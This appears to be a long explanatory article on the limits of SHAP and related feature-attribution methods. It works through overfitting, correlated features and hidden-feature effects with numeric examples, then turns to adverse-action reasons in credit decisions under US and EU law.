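The average can hide opposite effects. If a higher dose of a drug raises the predicted risk by 10 points for half the patients and lowers it by 10 for the rest, the average curve is flat. A simple remedy is an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each person. Here it would immediately show the two groups of patients, provided they are large enough to notice among hundreds of lines. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Significant Fibrosis in Steatotic Liver Disease*, which also uses American survey data, presents such plots alongside SHAP plots.

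The average also includes scores for many people who could not exist, and drawing separate lines doesn't fix this. Diastolic blood pressure, the lower reading, cannot exceed systolic pressure, the upper one. When the program sets everyone's systolic pressure to 100, a person with a diastolic pressure of 110 becomes physically impossible. No training record could provide evidence for what this person's score should be, but the model still produces one, and it enters the average.

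Correlated features make these cases common, so *A multi-stage stacking framework for accurate and interpretable life expectancy modeling* is wrong to claim that partial dependence plots show relationships "unconfounded by feature correlations". Marginal SHAP has the same weakness because it also fills in absent features without considering the known ones. Lundberg and his co-authors acknowledge that this can produce inputs no patient could have.

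### A simple model as a stand-in

An analyst can train a small decision tree or a linear model to imitate a black box's scores and then read the simpler model, instead of plotting the black box one feature at a time. This global stand-in works like LIME, except that it has to fit all patients at once. Analysts usually judge it by the share of variation in the black box's scores that it reproduces.

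The three-feature hospital model from the first section, with its 25-point interaction between lactate and blood pressure, shows why a high share can be misleading. Suppose half the patients have each feature, independently of the others. The best linear stand-in is

$$-1.25 + 22.5 \times \text{lactate} + 22.5 \times \text{blood pressure} + 5 \times \text{age}.$$

It reproduces 87% of the variance, yet it is wrong by 6.25 points for every patient. It predicts a negative risk for the healthiest patients and does not show the interaction.

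Effects in small groups are even easier to miss. The hypothetical pneumonia network lowered the predicted risk by 5 points for the one patient in ten with asthma. If predicted risks have a standard deviation of 10 points and asthma is unrelated to the other features, a stand-in that ignored asthma could still reproduce almost 98% of the variance. An auditor who relied on it would miss the model's most dangerous fault.

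A simple model can also put weight on the wrong features. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and his co-authors generated artificial outcomes from real people's features and made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved. As the curvature grew, a logistic regression put more weight on features that had played no part in producing the outcomes, because they helped compensate for the curve it could not fit. The experiment fitted the regression to outcomes, but a linear model fitted to the predictions of a curved black box would have the same difficulty. A simple model is therefore not always easier to interpret correctly, since readable coefficients are little use if the form of the model is badly wrong.

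### When a tiny average SHAP value hides a real effect

Researchers often drop features whose average absolute SHAP value is close to zero. But Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a model can still depend on a feature whose average is exactly zero. Taking absolute values stops one patient's positive SHAP value from cancelling another's negative one, but positive and negative effects can also cancel in the calculation of each patient's value.

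Their example is a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. A smaller invented case shows the same effect. Suppose a clinic's records cover equal numbers of women in their 30s, 40s and 60s, and only those in their 60s have been through menopause. The model can score all six combinations of age group and menopausal status, but only the three in bold occur in the records.

| Predicted risk | 30s | 40s | 60s |
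|---|---|---|---|
| Before menopause | **10%** | **20%** | 10% |
| After menopause | 60% | 10% | **40%** |

The model uses age, because among women who have not reached menopause the predicted risk doubles between the 30s and the 40s. The marginal SHAP value of age for a woman in her 30s is the mean of two changes in the prediction. When the program fixes her age first, it starts from the average prediction for the women in the records, 23.3%, and fills in the menopause field from those records, where two-thirds of women have not reached menopause. The average rises by 3.3 points to 26.7%. When the program fixes her age second, it starts from the average of the top row, 13.3%, and falls by 3.3 points to her own prediction of 10%. The two changes cancel. They also cancel for women in their 40s (−6.7 and +6.7) and 60s (−3.3 and +3.3), so age has a SHAP value of zero for every woman in the records.

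The cancellation depends on the three scores for combinations that never occur, such as the 60% for a woman in her 30s after the menopause. Changing those scores would change the SHAP values without affecting the prediction for any woman in the records. The model's designer could therefore choose scores that hide a feature. Bhattacharjee and her co-authors did essentially this for the ring, using an optimisation program to find suitable values.

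They address this by including the missing combinations in the average. The analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, so that every feature keeps its distribution but is no longer related to the others. The shuffled rows then serve as both the reference data and the cases to explain. In the example, this raises the average absolute SHAP value of age from zero to 4.4 points, which reveals the dependence.

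With this change a guarantee holds. If the SHAP values of a feature are zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model ignores that feature for all of them, and the reverse is also true. For averages that are small but not zero, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the model's scores lie between 0 and 1, it has $d$ features, and the average over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

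$$\text{average of } (f - g)^2 < d^2 \epsilon.$$

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if KernelSHAP's values are far from the true SHAP values.

The bound weakens as the number of features grows. With ten features and an average of 0.001, the mean squared difference is below 0.1, which still permits typical differences of about 30 percentage points. With 79 features, the same average gives a bound of 6.2, which excludes nothing because the squared difference between two scores from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. The average also runs over the shuffled patients. If real patients make up a small share of them, the error for real patients could be larger than the bound.

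With shuffled data, a small average is reassuring, but a large one is inconclusive because it may come entirely from scores for impossible patients. Bhattacharjee and her co-authors say there are better ways to select features, and offer their method to people who already use SHAP to do so. They don't measure how often ordinary training produces a hidden feature by accident. Until someone does, the theorem is a strong reason to distrust zeros in a model built by a party with something to hide, and a weaker reason to distrust them in other models. An analyst who wants to drop a feature can also refit the model without it and compare the two models on held-out data, but this tests whether accurate prediction requires the feature, not whether the original model used it.

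### Credit that depends on which feature came first

Even a perfect account of one fitted model may describe something that arose by chance in training. In data on breast tumours, the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei measure almost the same thing, so a model can predict equally well with any of them. The independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue in a 2026 preprint, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, that gradient boosting tends to give one such feature most of the credit, and that which feature gets it depends on chance.

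Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose the first tree splits on radius because it is slightly more useful than perimeter. That split removes much of the signal the two features share. According to Caraker and his co-authors, another split on radius then fits the remaining errors slightly better, and the advantage accumulates over thousands of trees.

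They tested this on artificial data with 5,000 cases and 50 features in ten groups of five. Features in the same group were correlated and contributed equally to the outcome. They repeated each procedure 50 times, ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value, and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical order. They then ran the same test on the breast tumour data, which has 30 features and 21 pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.9.

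| What the SHAP values explain | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 | Breast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.376 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 | – |
| Average over 30 retrained models | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.862 |
| Average over a varied set (DASH) | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.925 |

All 50 repetitions behind the tumour result used the same split of the same data, so the agreement of only 0.376 comes entirely from choices made in training. If a researcher published one of these rankings as a list of the most important measurements, another training run could easily overturn it.

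On the artificial data the differences are small, and the very large model is not a clean test of the explanation because it already had the lowest agreement when the features were uncorrelated, and its predictions were noticeably worse than those of the other models. An experiment that varied only the number of trees gives better evidence. As a single model gained trees, credit became steadily more concentrated within a group of correlated features. When the researchers spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged the SHAP values, the concentration stayed flat.

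The proposed remedy, DASH, trains 200 models with randomly chosen settings and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different members of a group. It discards the less accurate models, picks up to 30 that use the features in different ways, and averages their SHAP values. On the linear artificial data, retraining with new random seeds and averaging did as well as DASH and is much easier. DASH was better on the tumours and when the outcome included curves and interactions. In the latter case, agreement at a correlation of 0.9 was 0.887 for DASH, 0.857 for reseeding and 0.811 for a single model.

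A more stable ranking is not necessarily more correct. Caraker and his co-authors acknowledge that they score accuracy by whether correlated features receive equal credit, which DASH is designed to produce. If a deployed model uses radius and ignores perimeter, a chart that divides the credit between them is wrong about that model. The researchers therefore recommend using DASH to check a deployed model's rankings, not to replace its own SHAP values.

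The mismatch disappears if the hospital also predicts with the average of the models, because the SHAP values of an averaged score are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values. However, the averaged model is a larger black box than any single model in it. *Personalized survival probabilities for SARS-CoV-2 positive patients by explainable machine learning* averaged its SHAP values, in log-odds, over all the models in its ensemble.

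A companion preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), states the problem as a theorem about rankings taken from one model. Suppose two models predict equally well, but one relies more on radius and the other more on perimeter. A faithful ranking puts radius first for one model and perimeter first for the other, while a stable ranking gives the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete. (Complete here means that the ranking covers every pair of features, not that the attributions add up to the prediction.) The argument is simple if two such models exist, and the tumour experiment suggests that they often do. The sensible response for a clinician is to report radius, perimeter and area as one group.

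### Whether every accurate model has a short explanation

The difficulties so far concern how to summarise a model. A more radical claim is that some accurate models have no short explanation because the task itself has none. On this view, a page of text can no more capture such a model than it can list every number in a telephone directory.

A counting argument supports the claim in principle. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of patient, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules for calling each kind high or low risk. Only $2^{700}$ descriptions of 100 characters can be written with an alphabet of 128, so almost every rule is too irregular to describe in 100 characters, whatever the language.

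The length of an explanation also depends on the terms it can use. For example, a model might predict illness whenever an odd number of ten features is present, in data where each feature is an independent coin toss. This rule is easy to understand, but knowing nine of the features doesn't help to predict the model's output without the tenth, so the model's only term is an interaction of all ten. SHAP assigns every feature +0.05 for patients whom the model calls ill and −0.05 for the rest, and a reader could hardly guess the rule from ten equal bars. A short explanation may still exist in other terms when a summary built from single features and pairs fails.

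Medical tasks, however, tend to be more regular than rules drawn at random from all possible ones. Risk usually rises or falls fairly smoothly with age or a laboratory value, and many features act more or less separately. For pneumonia, an additive model with 56 terms nearly matched the neural network's AUC. Such simple models are often accurate enough on tables of named measurements, so the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, may include a readable one. Images are harder because a single pixel has no fixed meaning, and nobody has a short rule in terms of pixels that recognises pneumonia as well as a network does.

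A complicated model can be fitted to a simple task. The 6,765 trees of the mortality model may amount to a few dozen curves and some interactions with age, and the smooth patterns in its dependence plots make this plausible. A researcher could test this by fitting an additive model with a limited number of pairwise interactions to the same survey and comparing the two models on held-out people. If the additive model did as well, mortality in this survey would have a fairly short explanation, even if the trees do not. If it did worse, that would be some evidence that the task itself is complicated, but not proof, because another readable model might still succeed. The additive readmission model falls between these outcomes. It matched boosted trees but had thousands of terms, and nobody has shown whether a much shorter model could have done the same.

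## Models fitted to noise: how explanations hide overfitting

The summaries of the mortality model did not show whether its scores were accurate. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training data, which makes its scores less accurate for new patients. SHAP values cannot reveal this because their formula does not include the true outcome. They only divide the model's score among its inputs, and they add up exactly whether or not the score is accurate.

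### One memorised death

Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients die, and that their risk does not depend on their age or potassium level. One of the patients who died was 81 and had a potassium level of 5.4. A very flexible model trained on the hospital's records has memorised this death and predicts a 90% risk for anyone with the same two values. Its average prediction is 10% when neither value is known, 30% when only potassium is known, 10% when only age is known, and 90% when both are known. Potassium adds 20 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 50. Age adds 0 or 60, so its SHAP value is 30.

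The next year another 81-year-old arrives with a potassium level of 5.4. The model again predicts a 90% risk, and the chart again shows +50 for potassium and +30 for age, although this patient's actual risk is 10%. A model that had learned a real danger from thousands of patients could produce the same chart. The doctor may well find the chart convincing, because a high potassium level can disturb the heart's rhythm.

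### Models trained on random numbers

Researchers can create overfitting on purpose by training a model on features unrelated to the outcome. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) fitted a gradient-boosted model to 20 random features, none of them related to the outcome. The best possible model would have predicted the average outcome for every case. Theirs overfitted because the training set was small, and SHAP attributed the predictions to the features the model relied on. They also calculated permutation importance, which measures how much the prediction error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. On held-out data, it showed that none of the features mattered.

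*Feature Importance*, a chapter from an early edition of Molnar's textbook, applies permutation importance to both training data and new data. Molnar trained a support vector machine, another flexible type of model, on 200 cases with 50 random features. Its average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on the new data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean. Shuffling the feature that looked most important raised the error by 21% on the training data but only 4% on the new data.

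Some useless features get more credit than others. A decision tree chooses each split by trying the possible cut points and keeping the one that best separates the outcomes. A yes-or-no feature has only one cut point, while a measurement with 120 different values has 119, and so has many more chances to look useful by accident.

*Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) showed how fitting to noise affects SHAP. Loecher simulated 120 cases with an outcome unrelated to any of five features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. He fitted a random forest of 400 trees and repeated the experiment 100 times. Features with more distinct values tended to have higher SHAP values. In another version, the outcome occurred in 35% of cases in one category of the two-category feature and 65% in the other, and no other feature affected it. SHAP still inflated the four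 irrelevant features enough to distort the ranking. The forest's built-in importance measure, which adds up the improvement from every split, was even more biased.

Some researchers have chosen SHAP because they believe it avoids this problem. *Faking feature importance* (2022), for example, gives this as one reason for using it. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), a meta-analysis, notes that the bias also affects tree-based models other than random forests.

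In an example with real data, Loecher added passengers' identification numbers to a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. In the explanation for passenger 42, the identification number contributed the second most of the four features to the predicted chance of survival, and ticket class contributed the least. When he scrambled the numbers at random, the spread of their SHAP values hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the original numbers carried no useful information.

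A larger sample reduces the problem but may not remove it. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, simulated an outcome that depended on three of six features and fitted boosted trees to as many as 5,000 cases. At 5,000, the three irrelevant features together still received 20% of the total SHAP importance, and 32% when the outcome was noisier. A single decision tree gave them almost none. The researchers work for a company with a stake in a competing kind of decision tree, but an older, ordinary kind did nearly as well in this test.

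### Training data or held-out data

The choice between training and held-out data hardly arises for one new patient's chart, because that patient was not in the training data, but it does affect the average SHAP values that researchers publish as a ranking. Caraker and colleagues calculated their averages on cases they had used for nothing else, because SHAP values on training data are inflated for features the model has memorised. The potassium example shows why, since the 90% score applies to one narrow combination of values that the training data are certain to contain but that may be absent from a new set of patients.

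The opposing argument is that SHAP is meant to describe the model, including its mistakes. *Feature Importance* presents both sides and adds a practical reason to use training data. Developers often want to train the final model on every available case, which leaves none for the explanation. Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025) used training data partly for this reason in *OTCliM*, which predicts atmospheric turbulence from weather data. They also argue that a model's predictions are usually closer to the truth on its training data. This argument is weak by itself, because that closeness may be the result of overfitting. In their case it probably did little harm, since the models also predicted four held-out years accurately.

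Computing SHAP values on held-out data may not reveal overfitting, because a model can learn a false rule that applies to every patient. Suppose that, purely by chance, 15% of training patients with an odd record number died, against 5% of those with an even one. The model predicts these same rates, although the true risk is 10% for both groups. The record number has a SHAP value of +5 or −5 percentage points for every patient, so its average absolute value is 5 points on the training data and on any number of new patients.

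The Titanic model behaved similarly. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample of the cases, and the cases left out of that sample are called out-of-bag. Loecher found that using only out-of-bag cases reduced the credit for the passenger number but did not remove it. In an earlier paper, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), he also multiplied each SHAP value by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging, which eliminated the credit on the out-of-bag cases.

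Much of the dispute disappears once researchers say whether their ranking describes the model or the world. Loecher concludes that the "bias" he found is a true effect as a description of how the model works, because the trees use features with many values more often. It becomes a bias when someone treats the ranking as evidence about the world. An auditor would want to know that a model uses passenger numbers, and SHAP shows this better than permutation importance on held-out data. But the auditor can recognise this fault only because a passenger number is obviously meaningless, whereas a potassium level that the model uses by accident seems medically relevant.

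Choosing the reference data badly can make the explanation itself overfit. Conditional SHAP averages the model's score over reference cases that share the known feature values, and very few may match. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) gives an example with 100 cases and a model that ignores one of its two features. One case is an outlier, and no other case has the same value for the ignored feature. The average score among cases that match on that feature is therefore the outlier's score, and the ignored feature gets half the credit for it. Marginal SHAP would give that feature zero.

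### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

The Shapley formula can divide up a model's error instead of its score. The value function then becomes

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L\bigl(y_k,\, f_S(x_k)\bigr),$$

where $f_S(x_k)$ is the score for patient $k$ when only the features in $S$ are known, $y_k$ is what happened to that patient, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. A feature with a negative value reduces the error and one with a positive value increases it. This is how Lundberg and his co-authors detected the swapped operating rooms.

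In the record-number example, let $L$ be the squared difference between the score and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. The record number is the only feature, so its contribution is the change in $L$ when the record number becomes known.

| | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value of the record number | 5 points | 5 points |
| Error with the record number unknown | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
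| Error with the record number known | 0.0875 | 0.0925 |
| Contribution to the error | −0.0025 | +0.0025 |

The record number's SHAP value for the prediction is the same in both columns, but its contribution to the error changes sign. The record number appears useful on the training patients, but the model would do better without it on new patients, so an attribution of the error must be computed on held-out data.

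*LLpowershap* (2024) uses this approach to select features. Its $L$ is the logarithmic loss, a common measure of error for predicted probabilities. In its experiments, useless features had lower values on unseen data than on training data. Such features can still get nonzero values by chance, so the method adds artificial noise features and compares the real features' values with theirs. *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (2020) divides the gap between a neural network's test and training errors among the network's components, so each component's value measures its contribution to overfitting.

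Attributing a model's error to its features requires the true outcome, which a doctor does not know when choosing a treatment. The method can help developers remove useless features before a hospital adopts a model, but it can't replace the chart that explains a new patient's score.

### Correcting SHAP by splitting the sample

Loecher's proposed correction also relies on unseen cases, but it compares two sets of SHAP values instead of using the outcome directly. He splits the data in half and trains a separate forest on each half. For every case in one half, he then calculates SHAP values from both forests, only one of which was trained on that case. The two sets of values should be similar for a feature with a real effect, and nearly unrelated if each forest has fitted the noise in its own half.

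In a simulation with 240 cases and one relevant feature, the values from one forest accounted for 91% of the variation in the other's for that feature, and for at most 5% for each of the four irrelevant ones. Loecher fits a straight line for each feature $j$,

$$\phi_j^{\text{out}} = \beta_j\, \phi_j^{\text{in}} + \text{error},$$

and multiplies the original SHAP values by the slope $\beta_j$, which shrinks the values of irrelevant features toward zero.

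Loecher tested the method on 2,000 simulated cases with 50 features, five of them relevant, and measured how well each importance measure separated the relevant features from the rest. The AUC, here the chance that a relevant feature ranks above an irrelevant one, was 0.66 for ordinary SHAP, 0.73 for out-of-bag SHAP and 0.89 for the corrected values. The simulation was hard for ordinary SHAP because he chose all the relevant features from the ten with the fewest distinct values.

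The corrected values no longer add up to the score, so Loecher offers an optional rescaling that restores the total. This can be misleading when the score is wrong. In the potassium example, suppose the slope is 0.1 for potassium and 0.9 for age. The corrected values are 5 and 27, a total of 32. To reach the original 80 points, the rescaling multiplies both by 2.5, which gives 12.5 for potassium and 67.5 for age. Age then gets more than twice its original credit for a danger that doesn't exist. Leaving the total at 32 would be more informative, because the doctor could see from the missing 48 points that much of the score might be unreliable.

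*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes another cautious correction, which gives each feature a range of SHAP values and, in its pessimistic version, penalises features whose importance is unstable. This reduces the importance assigned to useless features with many distinct values, though the paper does not claim that it removes the bias completely.

### A SHAP ranking from 233 patients

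Clinical studies often have a few hundred patients and publish a SHAP ranking as one of their main results. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, studied 233 weight-loss surgery patients from one Saudi hospital. Diabetes had gone into remission in 147 of them. The researchers compared 14 types of model using 15 features, with 163 patients for training, 47 for tuning and 23 for the final test. A small neural network had the highest AUC on the test patients, 0.889.

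Only eight of the test patients were not in remission, so one of them could change the AUC by as much as 0.125. Picking the best of 14 models on the same few patients also tends to exaggerate that model's performance. The random forest had an AUC of 0.863 on the test patients but 0.694 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the rest. Part of that difference may come from using fewer features, because the paper describes the best cross-validated AUC, 0.707, both as a general result and as the result for models given only information from before surgery.

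The network's SHAP ranking put a variable abbreviated %WR first, with an average of 4.7 percentage points, followed by weight before surgery and body mass index before and after it. The researchers call the rankings hypothesis-generating, state that SHAP values are not causal effects, and list the lack of external validation as their most important limitation. They also note that they recorded many features at the same time as the outcome. One of these was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, which is part of the definition of remission. Removing the features recorded at follow-up lowered the network's AUC to 0.760.

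They nevertheless say the main benefit of the SHAP analysis is that it validates the model, because the top features agree with clinical knowledge. Five clinicians rated the explanations and gave their highest average score, 4.6, to an item about this agreement. But a model trained on noise would also often produce a ranking that looked sensible, because doctors had already chosen most of the 15 features as ones that might matter, and seven of them measured weight or weight loss. Five features picked at random would include at least two weight measures 82% of the time. A model that ranked an absurd feature first would still deserve suspicion.

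People can also easily find a medical reason for a bar after seeing it. The paper usually defines %WR as weight regain, but its list of variables defines it as weight reduction, and a reader would probably accept either at the top of the ranking. In the explanation for one patient, an HbA1c of 5.5% lowers the predicted chance of remission. The researchers attribute this to persistently high blood sugar, although 5.5% is well below the 6.5% limit they use to define remission.

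Another possible explanation is that the chart shows the probability of non-remission. The baseline on that chart is supposed to be the model's average predicted probability of remission, but it is 38.5%, which is far below the 63.1% of patients who were in remission and close to the 36.9% who were not. The choice of reference patients and the extra weight given to the smaller group in training could also explain some of the difference from 63.1%. If the chart does show non-remission, every bar means the opposite of what the text says, and a low HbA1c lowers the predicted probability of non-remission, as expected.

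Algeffari and colleagues checked the ranking's stability by recalculating the SHAP values on 200 random resamples of the training patients, and the same five features ranked highest in 70% of them. As they describe it, they explained the same network each time, so this check tests how much the ranking depends on the patients explained but not whether the network has overfitted. They also compared the network with a random forest, and the two models shared four of their top five features. This is more agreement than chance would produce, but both models were trained on the same patients and may have learned some of the same chance patterns.

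### Checks that expose overfitting

The simplest check is to compare a model's performance on training and held-out data. A model with a large gap may still predict well, as a random forest can even when it fits its training data almost perfectly. On held-out data, the model also has to do better than a simple rule, such as predicting the average for everyone, which Molnar's model of random numbers failed to do. With small samples, Molnar and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation. If developers also choose among models or settings, they should do so within each training portion, so that the test cases don't influence those choices.

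Calibration compares predicted risks with what happened. If 100 new patients each have a predicted risk of 90%, about 90 of them should have the outcome. Overfitted models usually make predictions that are too extreme, which the calibration slope measures. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In the record-number example, the model predicts 15% for some new patients and 5% for others, but 10% of each group die, so the slope is zero. Algeffari and colleagues plotted a calibration curve for their best cross-validated model but did not calculate the slope, which they list as future work.

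Shuffling the outcomes tests a SHAP ranking more directly. The researcher randomly reassigns the outcomes among the patients, repeats the whole analysis, including any feature selection and tuning, and records the largest average SHAP value. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large a value the procedure produces from noise alone. A value of 4.7 points with the original outcomes would be weak evidence of a real pattern if the top feature often reached 4 points with shuffled outcomes, but hard to attribute to chance if it rarely reached 1 point.

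Refitting the model on resampled data shows which parts of an explanation depend on a few patients. If a researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the original records, allowing repeats, any particular patient is missing from about 37% of such samples. More than a third of the refitted models would therefore be trained without the memorised death, and the bars of +50 and +30 would disappear from their explanations. Molnar and his co-authors did something similar with simulated data, drawing entirely new samples of 100 cases. They refitted a random forest to each sample and plotted the apparent effect of a feature that had no real effect on the outcome. The curves varied considerably between fits, although any one of them could have passed for a real effect.

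All these checks use data from one source, so they can miss shortcuts like those in the X-ray models. External validation can catch some of these shortcuts, and it also tests whether the model has learned chance patterns in its original sample. But it only tests the model's predictions, and a model can predict well at a second hospital even if some features in its SHAP ranking are there by chance. A researcher who presents the ranking as a finding about the disease should also train a new model on the second hospital's records and check whether the same features rank highest.

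## Credit refusals: which reasons the applicant is given

Researchers and doctors read the explanations in the medical cases, but in lending the applicant has a legal right to reasons. American lenders must tell refused applicants specifically why they said no, and European law gives applicants similar rights. A lender with a black-box model can use SHAP to find the features that lowered the applicant's score most, then put them into words as the reasons. However, several different lists of reasons can be correct for the same refusal.

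### What an American lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lending discrimination based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles refused applicants to a written statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to "indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

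The official interpretations of Regulation B add that the reasons must relate only to factors the scoring system used, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must include it in the notice, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records.

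The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to black-box models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The circular concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote describes methods such as SHAP as approximations whose accuracy the lender must be able to validate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is a fair warning about KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, but the footnote does not mention that two sets of exact SHAP values can give different reasons because they rest on different definitions.

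In a second circular, released on 19 September 2023, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using the checklist of common reasons in its own sample forms may not tick the nearest item if it does not accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

Neither circular is in effect now. The bureau withdrew both, along with many other guidance documents, in a notice published on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page still lists the 2022 circular. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, and a lender who used a model's complexity as an excuse would have to reconcile that with the regulation's text. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). *CFPB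 Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, reports that the bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, under which lenders with complex or "uninterpretable" models must still give specific, accurate reasons. The article may have misdated the 2022 circular, which is numbered 2022-03 and has much the same content.

### What European law adds

On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be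 enough. It suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems, including credit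 scoring, and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is separate from those duties but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it before December 2027.

### Compared with whom?

Even a simple scorecard has no single list of principal reasons for a refusal. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 100. It refuses an applicant who scores 80.

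| | Payment history | Age of accounts | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 35 | 20 | 25 | 80 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 28 | 30 | 108 |
| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 33 | 28 | 101 |

This applicant scores below the average for all applicants by 15 points on payment history, 8 on age of accounts and 5 on debt. Compared with the average for people who just passed, the shortfalls are 5, 13 and 3. The main reason for refusal is payment history in the first comparison and age of accounts in the second. Because the scorecard only adds points, the applicant's SHAP values are these shortfalls with the sign reversed, using the corresponding group as the reference data.

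The official interpretations of Regulation B allow both comparisons, and any other method that produces substantially similar results. Two lenders using the same scorecard could therefore give this applicant different main reasons, and both would comply. The applicant would learn more if the notice named the comparison group.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

When features are correlated, the reasons can differ even after the lender has fixed the comparison group. Suppose a score is 10 times a person's income band, coded 0 for low and 1 for high. The lender also records a postcode, coded 0 or 1, which the formula ignores. In the records, the postcode always matches the income band, and half the people are in each band, so the average score is 5.

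An applicant with both features at 1 scores 10. The SHAP values have to divide the 5 points between this score and the average, which requires the expected score for each set of known features:

| Features known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Income | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing income from all the records, so half of the incomes are high and the average score stays at 5. Conditional SHAP fills it in only from people with the same postcode, who all have high incomes, so the score is 10.

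In the marginal version, income adds 5 points whether it comes first or second, and the postcode always adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 5 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5. For a refused applicant with both features at 0, the values are the same with minus signs.

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* that marginal and conditional SHAP are both sound but measure different things. Marginal SHAP measures how the score changes when the program puts the applicant's value for one characteristic into other people's records. Conditional SHAP compares the average score of people who share some of the applicant's characteristics with the average among those who also share one more.

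For a refusal notice, the marginal version fits American law better. Regulation B limits the reasons to factors the system actually scored, and conditional SHAP would list the postcode, which the formula doesn't use. But marginal values can change even when no real applicant's score does. If the lender's formula were 10 times the postcode instead, everyone in the records would get the same score as before. Our first applicant's marginal values would switch to 0 for income and 5 for postcode, while the conditional values would stay at 2.5 each.

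Each version also has a practical weakness. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of features that no one in the records has, here a high income with a low-income postcode. Conditional SHAP needs an estimate of how every set of features relates to the rest, and its values depend on which features the analyst includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* shows that adding a duplicate feature changes the other attributions even when the model stays effectively the same. If the lender's records also contained local house prices, coded 0 or 1 and always matching income, each of the three features would get about 1.67, so income's share would fall by a third even though the formula uses only income.

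### Looking for discrimination by proxy

A lender can leave ethnicity out of a model and still disadvantage an ethnic group through a proxy, a permitted feature closely related to ethnicity. Postcode is the classic example, because American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods based on who lived there, a practice known as redlining.

The marginal values in the example, 5 and 0, show that the formula uses income and not postcode, which helps an auditor who wants to know which field to remove. The conditional values, 2.5 and 2.5, show that a person's postcode alone would be enough to predict the score. From these, the auditor can see that removing a field may change nothing, because another field carries the same information.

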